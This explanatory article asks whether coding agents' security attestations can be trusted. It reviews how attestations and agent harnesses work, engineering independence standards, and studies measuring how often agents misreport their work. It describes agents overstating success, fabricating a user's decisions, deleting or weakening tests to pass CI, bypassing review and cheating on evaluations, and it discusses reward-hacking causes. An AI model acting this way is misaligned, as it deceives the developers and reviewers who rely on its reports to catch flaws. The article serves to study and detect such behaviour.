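# Can coding agents be trusted to write the security attestations in their own code?

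## Security attestations and the agents that now write them

A security attestation is a statement, by a named or implied party, that a specific piece of code has a property or has passed a check. Software projects contain many of them. A few are formal records with cryptographic signatures, but most are short, such as a comment beside a risky line, a ticked box on a form, or the sentence "all tests pass." Human developers used to write nearly all of them, but coding agents now write them too. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back, with little step-by-step direction. Its attestations are often about code it wrote a few minutes earlier.

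### The four parts of an attestation

An attestation has four parts: the claim, the exact version of the code that the claim concerns, the party making it, and the evidence behind it. Here is a small one, in a line of Python:

```python
subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)  # nosec B602
```

The code passes the text in `cmd` to the operating system's shell, which executes any commands the text contains. An outsider who can influence that text can therefore run commands on the machine. Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, warns about this under its rule B602, and the `# nosec` comment makes Bandit skip that rule on that line. Whoever writes the comment is implicitly claiming that the warning does not matter there.

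The version is the code as it stood when someone added the comment. This is easy to overlook because the comment stays in place while code elsewhere changes. `cmd` might hold a fixed string in March and a customer's file name by June, and the comment would silence the warning in both months. The party is whoever committed the line. The project's history records an account name, but the committer may be a person or an agent using that person's login. The comment gives no evidence, so a reader can't tell from it whether someone traced where `cmd` comes from or just wanted the warning gone.

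Safety engineers have worked with most of these parts for decades. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the rules for aircraft software, describes claims as statements about some attribute of a system and evidence as the known facts that bear on them. It also explains that versions need clear labels because, without them, nobody could tell which artifacts an argument refers to, and the validity of the evidence would be in doubt. A test result, for example, is evidence only about the version of the code that was tested.

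### Where attestations appear

Most attestations sit in or around a pull request, a proposed code change that its author submits, with a description, for review before anyone merges it into the main code. Developers save their work in commits, which are snapshots of the code that each have an identifier and a short message. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change on its own machines. CI often also runs a static scanner, a program such as Bandit that reads source code without executing it and flags patterns that tend to cause security holes.

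Seven kinds of attestation turn up along this route.

| Kind | Example | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | `# nosec B602` | A scanner's warning does not matter here |
| Safety comment | `// SAFETY: i < len, checked above` | A risky operation is safe where it stands, for the reason given |
| Checklist | `[x] All user input is validated` | Someone considered the item, and it holds |
| Report of tests or scans | "All 212 tests pass, scan clean" | A run took place on this code, with this result |
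| Claim of review | "Reviewed for injection flaws, none found" | Someone read the change and looked for problems |
| Commit sign-off | `Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>` | A named person stands behind the commit, under the project's rules |
| Signed provenance | A signed record that a build service made a package from commit `4f9c2e1` | The package came from this source by this process |

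These attestations differ in kind rather than in strength. A report that the tests passed describes an event, and a log can show whether it happened. A safety comment is an argument, so a person or program has to check its reasoning against the code. Signed provenance covers only where a package came from, so it can be genuine even when the package has many vulnerabilities.

### How a coding agent works

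*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. It describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that connects the model to files, commands and the user. Harnesses vary widely in size. The smallest in the sample has roughly 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command shell.

The core of a harness is a loop, which *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes for an agent named SuperCoder. On each turn, the harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the message history. If the model answers with tool calls, which are requests to read a file, edit it or run a command, the harness executes them, adds the results to the history and starts another turn. The loop ends when the model answers with only text, or when the agent runs out of turns or time.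 *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) attributes the same broad design to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

That last piece of text is usually the agent's work report, its account of what it did. Commit messages and pull request descriptions are also work reports. The basic loop has no step that compares the report with the tool results. The model generates "all tests pass" from whatever its prompt contains, as it does any other sentence. Some harnesses add a check when the agent tries to finish; Barbaste and colleagues list "verify-on-stop guards" among the design patterns they found.

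Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a broken export feature. The agent edits the relevant file and runs the full test suite, and two tests fail. It edits the file again and reruns only those two tests, which pass. Then it reports, "Export fixed, all tests pass." The transcript, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, its commands and the outputs it received, shows that the full suite never ran on the final version, so it does not support the claim. The claim could still be true if the second edit broke nothing else, but it is a misreport. A misreport is a statement about one's own work that the transcript contradicts or does not support, regardless of intent.

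Compaction is one of two features of modern harnesses that widen the gap between the report and the transcript. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness shortens the history when it grows past a threshold. *RocketSmith* (2026) mentions both summarizing old turns and removing them. By the time the model writes its report, the test output may no longer be in its prompt. A harness that saves the session can still keep the original output on disk, which is the record a checker needs.

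The other is the subagent, a second agent instance that the main agent launches for part of the job. According to *RocketSmith*, a subagent has its own instructions, tools and context, and the main agent receives only a summary of its final response. So when a work report includes the statement "a security review found no issues," the main agent may be passing on a summary of another agent's work report. The subagent's transcript, if the harness kept one, shows which commands the reviewer ran.

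### What an agent can write or edit

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, notes that agents now run commands, install packages, edit files, run tests and push code to shared repositories. Many developers also let them act without approving each step, and the agent then has the same access as the developer's own account.

An agent in that position can directly write six of the seven kinds of attestation in the table. It can add a suppression, write the argument in a safety comment, tick the boxes, and describe tests and reviews in the pull request. It can also add the sign-off, since Git, the standard tool for recording commits, fills in whatever name the machine's owner has configured. The exception is signed provenance, as long as a separate build service creates the record and the agent cannot reach the signing key.

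The agent can also edit much of the evidence for an attestation, which matters more. OWASP warns that agents get CI to pass by deleting failing tests, weakening what the tests require, replacing the component under test with a stand-in, or writing tests that expect the buggy behavior. Agents can change the CI configuration itself. They also routinely edit files outside the request, and reviewers focused on the requested change miss those edits. OWASP considers this the most common way that review of agents' work fails.

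A passing CI result therefore needs further scrutiny. The check is mechanical, because a program run on the code produces the verdict without anyone's judgment, but that does not make it independent of the agent. A check is independent only when another party runs, configures and judges it, out of the agent's reach. A test suite that the agent has rewritten fails that condition even if it runs on someone else's machine.

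### Why engineers separated checking from building

The rule that builders should not be the only ones to check their own work is much older than AI. In an annex to its standard 1012 on software verification, IEEE (2005), the professional body of electrical and electronics engineers, divided independence into three kinds. (The current edition, IEEE (2025), also covers hardware and whole systems.)

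*Technical independence* requires checkers who took no part in development and who form their own understanding of the problem, because people close to a solution overlook subtle errors in it. If the checkers share a tool with the developers, they should test it first, in case it hides the errors they are looking for. *Managerial independence* puts the checkers in a separate organization, which chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. *Financial independence* keeps the checkers' budget out of the developers' control, so that the developers cannot cut funding for an investigation they dislike.

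An office can be managerially independent of a program without being financially independent of it. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that reported to the center's director instead of the Shuttle program. But the program provided part of the money for this work.

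Separation also has a drawback. The National Academies report that, in the US Air Force's experience, findings take longer to arrive the further the checkers are from daily development. Perhaps for this reason, the standards do not require full separation everywhere. IEEE associates the strictest arrangement, which has all three kinds of independence, with software whose failure could cause deaths, the loss of a mission or very large financial losses. It also describes "embedded" checkers, who work beside the developers, attend the same reviews and depend on them for resources, and it rates all three kinds of independence as minimal for them.

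DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, quantifies the same idea. A separate safety assessment first assigns the software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have. DO-178C then sets objectives for that level, some of which a project must meet "with independence." Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* counts 5 such objectives out of 26 at Level D, where a failure would be minor, 8 of 62 at Level C, 21 of 69 at Level B, and 33 of 71 at Level A, where a failure would be catastrophic. (Another common count of the independent objectives is three lower at each level.) Independence first applies to the code itself at Level B, where the additions that Holloway and Graydon list include an independent showing that the source code complies with its detailed requirements.

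LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a testing-tool vendor's summary of the official commentary on DO-178C, explains that independence requires only that someone other than the developer do the checking, or a tool that achieves the equivalent. A separate company or reporting line is not necessary. Where independence is required, the person who writes the code may not write the tests against its detailed requirements. The purpose is to keep a single misinterpretation from getting into both the design and the verification.

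### One system in three roles

A coding agent can write code, write and run the tests, and then attest that the result is ready. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) identifies three ways in which passing tests can mislead when the same agent does all of this.

The first concerns incentives. If the agent keeps working until the visible tests pass, then passing them becomes the goal, and far more programs pass a given set of tests than satisfy the specification. Sion and April measure the damage with what they call the evaluation gap,

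$$\Delta_{eval} = \Pr[\text{passes visible tests}] - \Pr[\text{passes hidden tests}]$$

where the hidden tests come from the same specification but the agent never sees them. An agent that passes the visible tests on 95 tasks out of 100 and the hidden ones on 70 has a gap of 25 percentage points.

The second is the misinterpretation that worried the aircraft engineers. Suppose the specification requires download links to expire after 24 hours, meaning 24 hours after creation, but the agent takes it to mean 24 hours after last use. It writes both the code and the tests that way, so the tests pass, but a leaked link keeps working as long as someone clicks on it at least once every 24 hours.

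The third can occur even when the agent implements everything correctly. If the agent tests only the behaviors it thought of, a later change can break another behavior without causing any test to fail.

Sion and April then adapt IEEE's three kinds of independence to agents. A technically independent verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or artifacts. A managerially independent one is outside the builder's control, so the builder's own loop does not start, configure or stop it. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, meaning that the verifier gains nothing from the builder's success. A reviewing subagent does poorly by this standard and, in IEEE's terms, looks a lot like an embedded checker. It may have a fresh context, but the agent whose code it reviews launches it and writes up its findings.

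Partial separation still seems to help. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services and found that a verifier with a fresh context caught more of them than the builder's own tests did (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), though it occasionally expected the wrong result. Using a model from a different provider did not improve detection further. Three services is a small sample, and *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) warns that separate agents can share blind spots if their models learned from similar data or if they received the same incomplete requirements. For a related reason, the automotive team in *Generation and Verification* (2026) lets developers run a code checker directly, in addition to letting the agent call it when the agent judges a check useful. The model that wrote the code is in a poor position to judge whether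 it needs checking.

All four parts of an attestation need reconsidering when an agent supplies them. The claim takes no effort to write. The version may be one that the agent has since edited. The agent, as the party making the claim, cannot be held accountable for it, which is why OWASP wants a human owner for every change an AI tool generates. The agent may also have made the evidence, or been able to alter it. Someone deciding whether to accept an attestation needs to know whether any evidence that the agent could not have made or altered would have been different if the claim were false.

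## How often coding agents misreport their own work

In the closest study of real sessions so far, more than a third of coding agents' work reports contained at least one misreport. Serious cases are much rarer, and the one study that counted them separately found them in around 2% of sessions. Other published rates vary more widely, mostly because researchers counted different things.

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, *SWE-chat*, which collects real sessions from open-source developers who chose to log their agents' work in public repositories. It holds about 6,000 sessions, with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls, and is still growing. Three of the four studies of real use described below draw on it, so their results overlap.

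### Misreports that developers catch

One way to find misreports is to look for developers complaining about them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. About a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The study counted *episodes*, meaning breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. A second pass discarded nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people then reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

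Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode can be labeled with more than one problem. In one example, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all 10 items were in place and that the whole chain worked. The developer's next message was a database error about a missing column.

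The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not the chance that a session contains a misreport. It corresponds to roughly 3,640 episodes across 20,574 sessions, so even if every episode occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would have one.

The true share of sessions with a misreport is probably higher, because a misreport is counted only if the developer notices the problem and says so in the chat. The count misses sessions where the developer believes the false report or fixes the code without comment. A false security attestation is harder to notice than a broken button, because a program usually behaves the same whether or not anyone scanned it.

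Tang and colleagues also found that between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes of all kinds became rarer per developer message, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew. Misreports could still have become rarer over that period. For example, if developers objected 10 times per 100 messages at the start and 6 times at the end, and the misreporting share rose from 20% to 25%, objections to misreports would have fallen from 2 per 100 messages to 1.5.

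The growth in misreporting's share of episodes is statistically significant across the whole collection, but not within code-editor or command-line sessions taken separately. Misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), and the command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix may explain part of the trend.

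### Checking reports against transcripts

A more direct method is to compare randomly chosen reports with the transcripts, whether or not anyone complained. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one work report from each session that had one. They excluded 16 reports that were out of scope and 16 that they could not resolve, which left 435.

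One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They called a claim *unfaithful* if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably further than the records supported. The absence of a test alone was not enough. "Misreport" has nearly the same meaning here.

They found that 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. With a sample this size, chance alone could move the 37.24% figure by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction.

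The figure may also be too low, because the researchers could not settle every claim and counted a report as clean if its only doubtful claims stayed unsettled. It could differ for other developers, since those in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public code. Sessions that ended in failure may be missing, because a developer who abandons the output may never commit the log. Yang and colleagues describe the figure as a result for their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

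### What the false claims are about

The same researchers used a different sample to study what kinds of claims go wrong. They took self-reporting problems that Tang's team had already identified and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or corrected it. They could classify 339 claims, which they sorted into four categories and eleven subtypes. A claim can belong to more than one.

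| Category | What was wrong | Claims | Example from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Part of the work was missing | 110 | "All changes are in place" for new dropdown menus, but the page's own add and edit controls still used text boxes |
| | The code failed under a condition it should have handled | 71 | "All tasks complete" for restoring database indexes, but the code skipped some tables that needed them |
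| | A partial result stood in for proof that the whole thing worked | 56 | A plugin passed a test with a mock client, and the agent predicted a normal startup, but the real one hung |
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Result of a check | 21 | A linter's summary line became "All clean" |
| | What the agent had done | 13 | Tooltips added in "7 locations", one of which had received only supporting code |
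| | A number | 11 | 14 pending to-do items, when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | Unproven cause | 25 | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence that had several possible causes |
| | Wrong technical rule | 17 | A tool supposedly printed no completion message in trial runs, but the user had a trial run that printed it |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong part of the software | 13 | An edit to a settings page, reported as a change to a different screen |
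| | Wrong version | 12 | A fix "already on that PR", which had merged an hour before the fix existed |
| | Wrong source | 3 | The agent traced a piece of HTML to the wrong component |

Only 21 of the 339 claims, about 6%, misstated what a check had found. Far more often, the agent did real work but drew too broad a conclusion from it. A reviewer who confirms that the tests ran and passed would therefore catch only a small share of the claims in this table.

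These proportions cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. A missing dropdown menu is easier to notice than a misread scan, so errors in reported checks could make up a larger share of the misreports that nobody challenged.

### False claims beside real edits and passing tests

Two of the cases show how a report can be wrong when nearly everything in it is true.

In one case, a developer asked an agent to bring an existing pull request up to date. The pull request came from a contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done." The test results were correct, but they couldn't show whether the pull request contained the change. The agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the fork. The developer saw that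 the pull request still had conflicts and questioned the report. The agent's next push didn't reach the fork either. Eventually it found the mistake, pushed the merge to the right branch and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to it.

The other case involved a tool that lets developers resume saved sessions. The agent had to exclude sessions that already belonged to the main branch from the list for other branches. It added a lookup to find those sessions and a loop to filter them out. The tests passed, and the agent reported that the function now filtered the list. But when the latest commit contained a saved checkpoint, an earlier line in the code returned before the lookup ran, so the filter had nothing to compare against and let every session through.

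Many security controls can be correct and pass their tests, yet never run on one path through the program. If a permission check is missing from one path, the statement "access is restricted to administrators" would be false for that path, and neither the test log nor the new lines of code would show it. To find the gap, someone has to trace the other routes to the same operation.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user, with a median of 3, and one case in ten needed about nine or more. The average case used 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, but the median was only 5.6, so a few long repairs account for much of the total. Users also sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample of messages from other sessions. These figures cover only errors that somebody caught during the session. A false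 claim that survives until after a release could do a good deal more damage, but these data can't show how much.

### A detector that checks each claim

Few developers will compare every report with a transcript that may run to hundreds of tool calls. Yang and colleagues therefore built FaithDetector, a program that makes the comparison for them. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model the complete work report and the transcript up to that point. The model picks out the claims it can check, compares each one with the transcript using the taxonomy above, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts and its reasons. FaithDetector withholds everything that happened after the report, so the model can't simply look for the user's complaint.

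The researchers tested the detector on 2,356 claims with a clear verdict, taken from the reports they had labeled by hand. It found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (recall), and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful (precision). For every 100 unfaithful claims in the test, it found about 87, missed about 13, and wrongly flagged about 9 faithful ones.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found about 60 out of 100 and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding errors that the model misses when given a general request. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll," but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the model had missed with the simpler request. The two setups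 also asked for answers in different forms, so the taxonomy may not account for all of the improvement.

The number of false alarms depends on how common false claims are. The published percentages imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims, or one in five, were false. That is about 387 true claims for every 100 false ones, and the 9 false alarms come from those 387. If a team's agents were more accurate and only one claim in twenty was false, there would be 1,900 true claims for every 100 false ones. If the detector still wrongly flagged about 2.2% of true claims, it would raise about 43 false alarms alongside its 87 correct ones, so only about two-thirds of its alarms would be right.

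FaithDetector also isn't a mechanical check as defined earlier, because its verdict is a model's judgment. Some of its false alarms reflect a stricter standard than the human annotators used. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file. The command normally creates that file, but nobody had checked that it was there. FaithDetector's mistakes may also overlap with the annotators' mistakes, which would make it look more accurate than it is. It also needs the transcript, so a reviewer who receives only the pull request can't use it.

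### How many misreports are serious

A count of every false claim doesn't distinguish a wrong number of to-do items from an invented approval. The AI research group Transluce tried to make this distinction in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the group's own work. The group measured *overselling*, which means telling the user something that would lead a reasonable person to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the transcript supported.

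A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against a written rubric. The rubric excluded honest mistakes that the agent could not easily have avoided and gaps that the agent disclosed in the same message. It counted claims that the agent later corrected. An instance was *severe* if it was flagrant, such as a made-up test result, or if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. For each severe verdict, a different model made the best case that the behavior was absent and then decided whether the verdict should stand.

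By this measure, agents oversold their work in 34.7% of the 4,788 public sessions and did so severely in 1.8% (about 86 sessions). In Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%. Agents also weakened or bypassed some form of review in about 15% of the public sessions, and did so severely in about 2%.

In one of the severe cases, an agent fabricated a record of a user's decisions. The user had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and write the answers to a file, which other agents would then treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, so the user never saw a question and the agent received sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent's reasoning stated a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. The agent then recorded these choices as decisions, committed the file and presented a summary. When the user asked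 where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had made them all up.

The file did little practical damage because it sat on a side branch and the agent reverted it after the user objected. But it looked just like a real record of a person's choices, and the agents meant to rely on it could not have told from its contents that it wasn't one. An invented security approval could look equally genuine, and a reviewer could detect it only by checking the transcript or asking the person named in the record.

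Most overselling was milder. In a borderline case, an agent added a link to a website's sidebar, deployed the change and listed the link under "Verified working." The page was behind a login, so the agent had never seen it. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check at a glance.

The 1.8% figure is probably too low. Transluce called a case severe only when it could be proved from the transcript alone, and the transcript often didn't show how much a skipped test mattered. Omissions were even harder to prove, because the judge had to check the whole session to confirm, for example, that an agent had called a change ready to merge without running a required review.

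### Descriptions that do not match the code

People who review a pull request often have no transcript, only the description and the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the two for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

$$s = 0.3\,s_{scope} + 0.4\,s_{files} + 0.3\,s_{task}$$

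The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The files term falls if, for example, the description mentions new tests but no test file has changed. The task term measures whether the wording fits the type of change, such as a bug fix. The researchers classed a pull request as highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61.

Only 406 pull requests (1.7%) did. The researchers then read 432 pull requests with full or partial mismatches and sorted them by type. In 45.4% of these, the description mentioned changes that were not in the code. Descriptions left out significant changes in another 22.0% and had placeholder or boilerplate text in 18.8%.

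The score is imprecise. In a test on 600 pull requests that two people had labeled by hand, 74.2% of those it flagged were misaligned, and it found only 54.8% of the misaligned ones. If those rates held for the full set, the true total would be around 550, or 2.4%, though this is a rough correction because the 600 were not a simple random sample. A larger problem is that the score can't evaluate most claims. A description that says "this change prevents SQL injection" would score well if it were a suitable length and the right kinds of files had changed, even if the code were still vulnerable.

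The rate also varied between agents, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Some of the difference may come from abandoned work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it," which suggests that some agents announced work they never delivered. Developers merged 115 of the highly inconsistent pull requests, or 28.3%, compared with 80.0% of the others. Reviewers seem to have spotted many of the mismatches, though they may have rejected those pull requests for other reasons.

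### Why the figures run from under 2% to 37%

Benchmark studies can produce higher rates of misreporting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where a program can check the database to see whether the agent succeeded. Agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success on 75.8% of the tasks they failed. This figure covers only failed tasks, so the share of all tasks with a false claim of success is lower. At the same rate, an agent that failed 20% of its tasks would falsely claim success on about 15% of all tasks.

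| Study | Counted out of | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Failed benchmark tasks | The agent reported success | 75.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports, one per session | Any false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
| Transluce, public sessions | Sessions | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of developer pushback | Pushback over an inaccurate report | 22.58% |
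| Transluce, own sessions | Sessions | Any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce, public sessions | Sessions | Severe overselling only | 1.8% |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests | Description highly inconsistent with the code | 1.7% |

The largest gap is due to severity. In the same sessions and with the same judge, Transluce found a rate of 34.7% when counting minor cases and 1.8% when counting only severe ones. The 1.7% for pull requests is close to the rate of severe overselling only by coincidence, because it comes from a score that detects obvious mismatches of any importance and can't detect a false statement about a test.

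A report with ten claims has ten chances to contain a false one, so the share of reports with a false claim is higher than the share of claims that are false. In the sample that Yang and colleagues used for their detector, about one claim in five was unfaithful. That figure is arguably more relevant than 37% to somebody deciding whether to believe a single attestation, although it covers all kinds of claims.

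The two highest figures from real use, 37.24% and 34.7%, are close, but both come from SWE-chat. Their agreement shows that human annotators and a model judge reach similar results on similar data, not that the rate would be the same elsewhere. The two teams also defined misreporting differently. Transluce judged whole sessions, which can contain many reports, while Yang's team judged one report per session, so one would expect Transluce's rate to be clearly higher. The likely reason it isn't is that Transluce excused errors the agent could not easily have avoided, such as a misunderstanding of how the code worked, while Yang's team counted them.

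The rate also seems to depend on who is using the agents. Under the same rubric, it was six times higher for the public sessions than for Transluce's own. The two groups may differ in their tasks, models and instructions, and the study can't show which of these explains the gap. For a team that runs 50 sessions a week, the public rate of severe cases would mean about one a week, and the internal rate about one every 20 weeks. A team that wants to know its own rate will have to check a sample of its transcripts.

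### What is known about security claims

None of these samples isolates claims about security. Transluce treats some false security claims as severe, such as a report that a login check is enforced when the transcript shows otherwise, but it doesn't say how many it found. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) examines how pull requests refer to vulnerabilities, but leaves checking whether the security claims are correct to future work. So the rate of false security attestations could be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

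The closest evidence comes from a controlled experiment on what agents leave out. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from five real C and C++ projects at places that had once contained a known memory-safety flaw. They asked agents to write the missing code, then ran an attack to see whether the flaw was back.

When it was, the agents rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its final responses and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. The other three agents never did. Yet when the researchers asked three of the five agents to review what they had just written for bugs, the agents named the exact flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. (The review test used a somewhat different subset of the runs, so the two sets of numbers are not a perfect match.)

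Nobody had asked the agents about security, and they said nothing false about it, so this silence is not strictly a misreport. But someone who reads a confident summary with no warnings may well assume the agent saw no problem. A tool like FaithDetector would not help, because it compares claims with the transcript and there is no claim to compare. The absence of a warning in a work report is therefore very weak evidence that the code is safe.

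## Why agents misreport, and whether newer models do it less

Most explanations of misreporting begin with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a test suite, a person or another model. It rarely has access to everything the agent did, so a false report can score as well as a true one.

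Newer models do better on most published measures, in some cases by a factor of ten. But many of those measures come from the companies that sell the models, and there is less evidence about long, hard-to-check tasks, where misreporting seems to be worst.

### Rewarding work that looks successful

Suppose an agent has failed at a task and is about to write its report. If it claims success and the grader believes it, it earns 1. If the grader exposes the claim, it earns 0. An honest admission earns some partial credit $a$. When the grader exposes false claims with probability $d$, a false claim earns $1-d$ on average, so honesty pays better only if

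$$a > 1 - d$$

If a grader exposes 60% of false claims, and accepted claims earn 1 while exposed claims and admissions earn 0, a false claim earns 0.4 on average. Because that is more than an admission earns, training will reinforce false claims even if the agent has no intent to deceive.

In April 2025, Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat, which it had no means of doing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it explained that reasoning models can learn to lie about finishing a task because this earns a high reward in training. To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish them. When OpenAI removed the charts from a set of questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

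Impossible tasks suit this kind of training because any claim of success on them must be false. Ordinary tasks offer the grader no such certainty, and the honesty does not seem to carry over to them fully. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve later models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on file reviews that they could have completed. The files fit within each model's context, and the researchers broke no tools. When agents skipped files, they explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of cases.

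### Apparent success in practice

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described the same problem from a user's side in an April 2026 Redwood Research post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The post draws mostly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking," meaning the model behaves as if it aims to look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims.

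In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. In another, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program switch between jobs while it waits. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and the agent described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility.

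To stop agents from quitting early, Greenblatt also let them finish only after they output a sentence saying they had completed the task and gone through an entire checklist. Agents sometimes output the sentence when it was false. A team that makes its agents tick a security checklist before opening a pull request also relies on what the agents report about their own work.

Greenblatt mainly blames poor grading of hard-to-check tasks, and guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had skipped them. Training may also have penalized long runs or cut them off, which would explain why Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before it ran out of context. These are one user's impressions. Greenblatt notes that running agents unattended on very difficult tasks probably makes the problems more common, and expects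 far fewer of them on typical software tasks with close supervision.

### One score for a whole run, and goals that training never separated

Some false claims may survive training because they make no difference to the score. An agent can take 200 steps and receive a single score at the end. If it fixes a bug and falsely reports having run the linter, the reward for the fix also makes such false reports more likely. Over many runs this effect should roughly average out, since false reports also appear in runs that fail. But if the score doesn't depend on the report, training doesn't discourage them either.

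This would explain why false claims turn up beside real edits and passing tests, as they did in the cases Yang and colleagues collected, but other explanations fit too. Testing this properly would mean training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a single score and the other with a separate score for the accuracy of its report.

Another possibility is that the model learned the wrong goal because two goals led to the same behavior in training. When running the tests takes one command, an agent that aims to report accurately will run them, see them pass and report that they passed. An agent that aims to report success may do the same, since doing the work is the easiest way to reach that goal, so the grader cannot distinguish the two. Their behavior differs only when the work is difficult or slow, for example because the bug is hard to fix or the test suite takes hours.

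If this is right, misreporting should get worse as tasks get harder, and there is some evidence that it does. Smyth and colleagues note that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on its hardest agent tasks. METR also documented agents fabricating accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR estimates a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test, but the estimate could hardly move that far unless cheating was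 common on the longest tasks.

Task difficulty doesn't point to a single cause of misreporting. Hard tasks are also harder to grade, which lowers $d$, and agents fail at them more often, so they have more failures that they could misreport. The file reviews that Smyth and colleagues used don't fit well with the idea that the goals diverge only when the work takes a lot of effort, because opening another file takes an agent very little.

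The evidence suggests that training matters more than ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI concluded that the details of each model's training substantially shape this behavior. Of the proposed causes, rewarding apparent success has the best support, since GPT-5 misreported less after OpenAI changed what it rewarded. The other two are plausible but largely untested.

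### The case for trusting newer models more

If training causes misreports, better training should reduce them, and developers have a commercial reason to try. Even Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problems described in the April post would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear.

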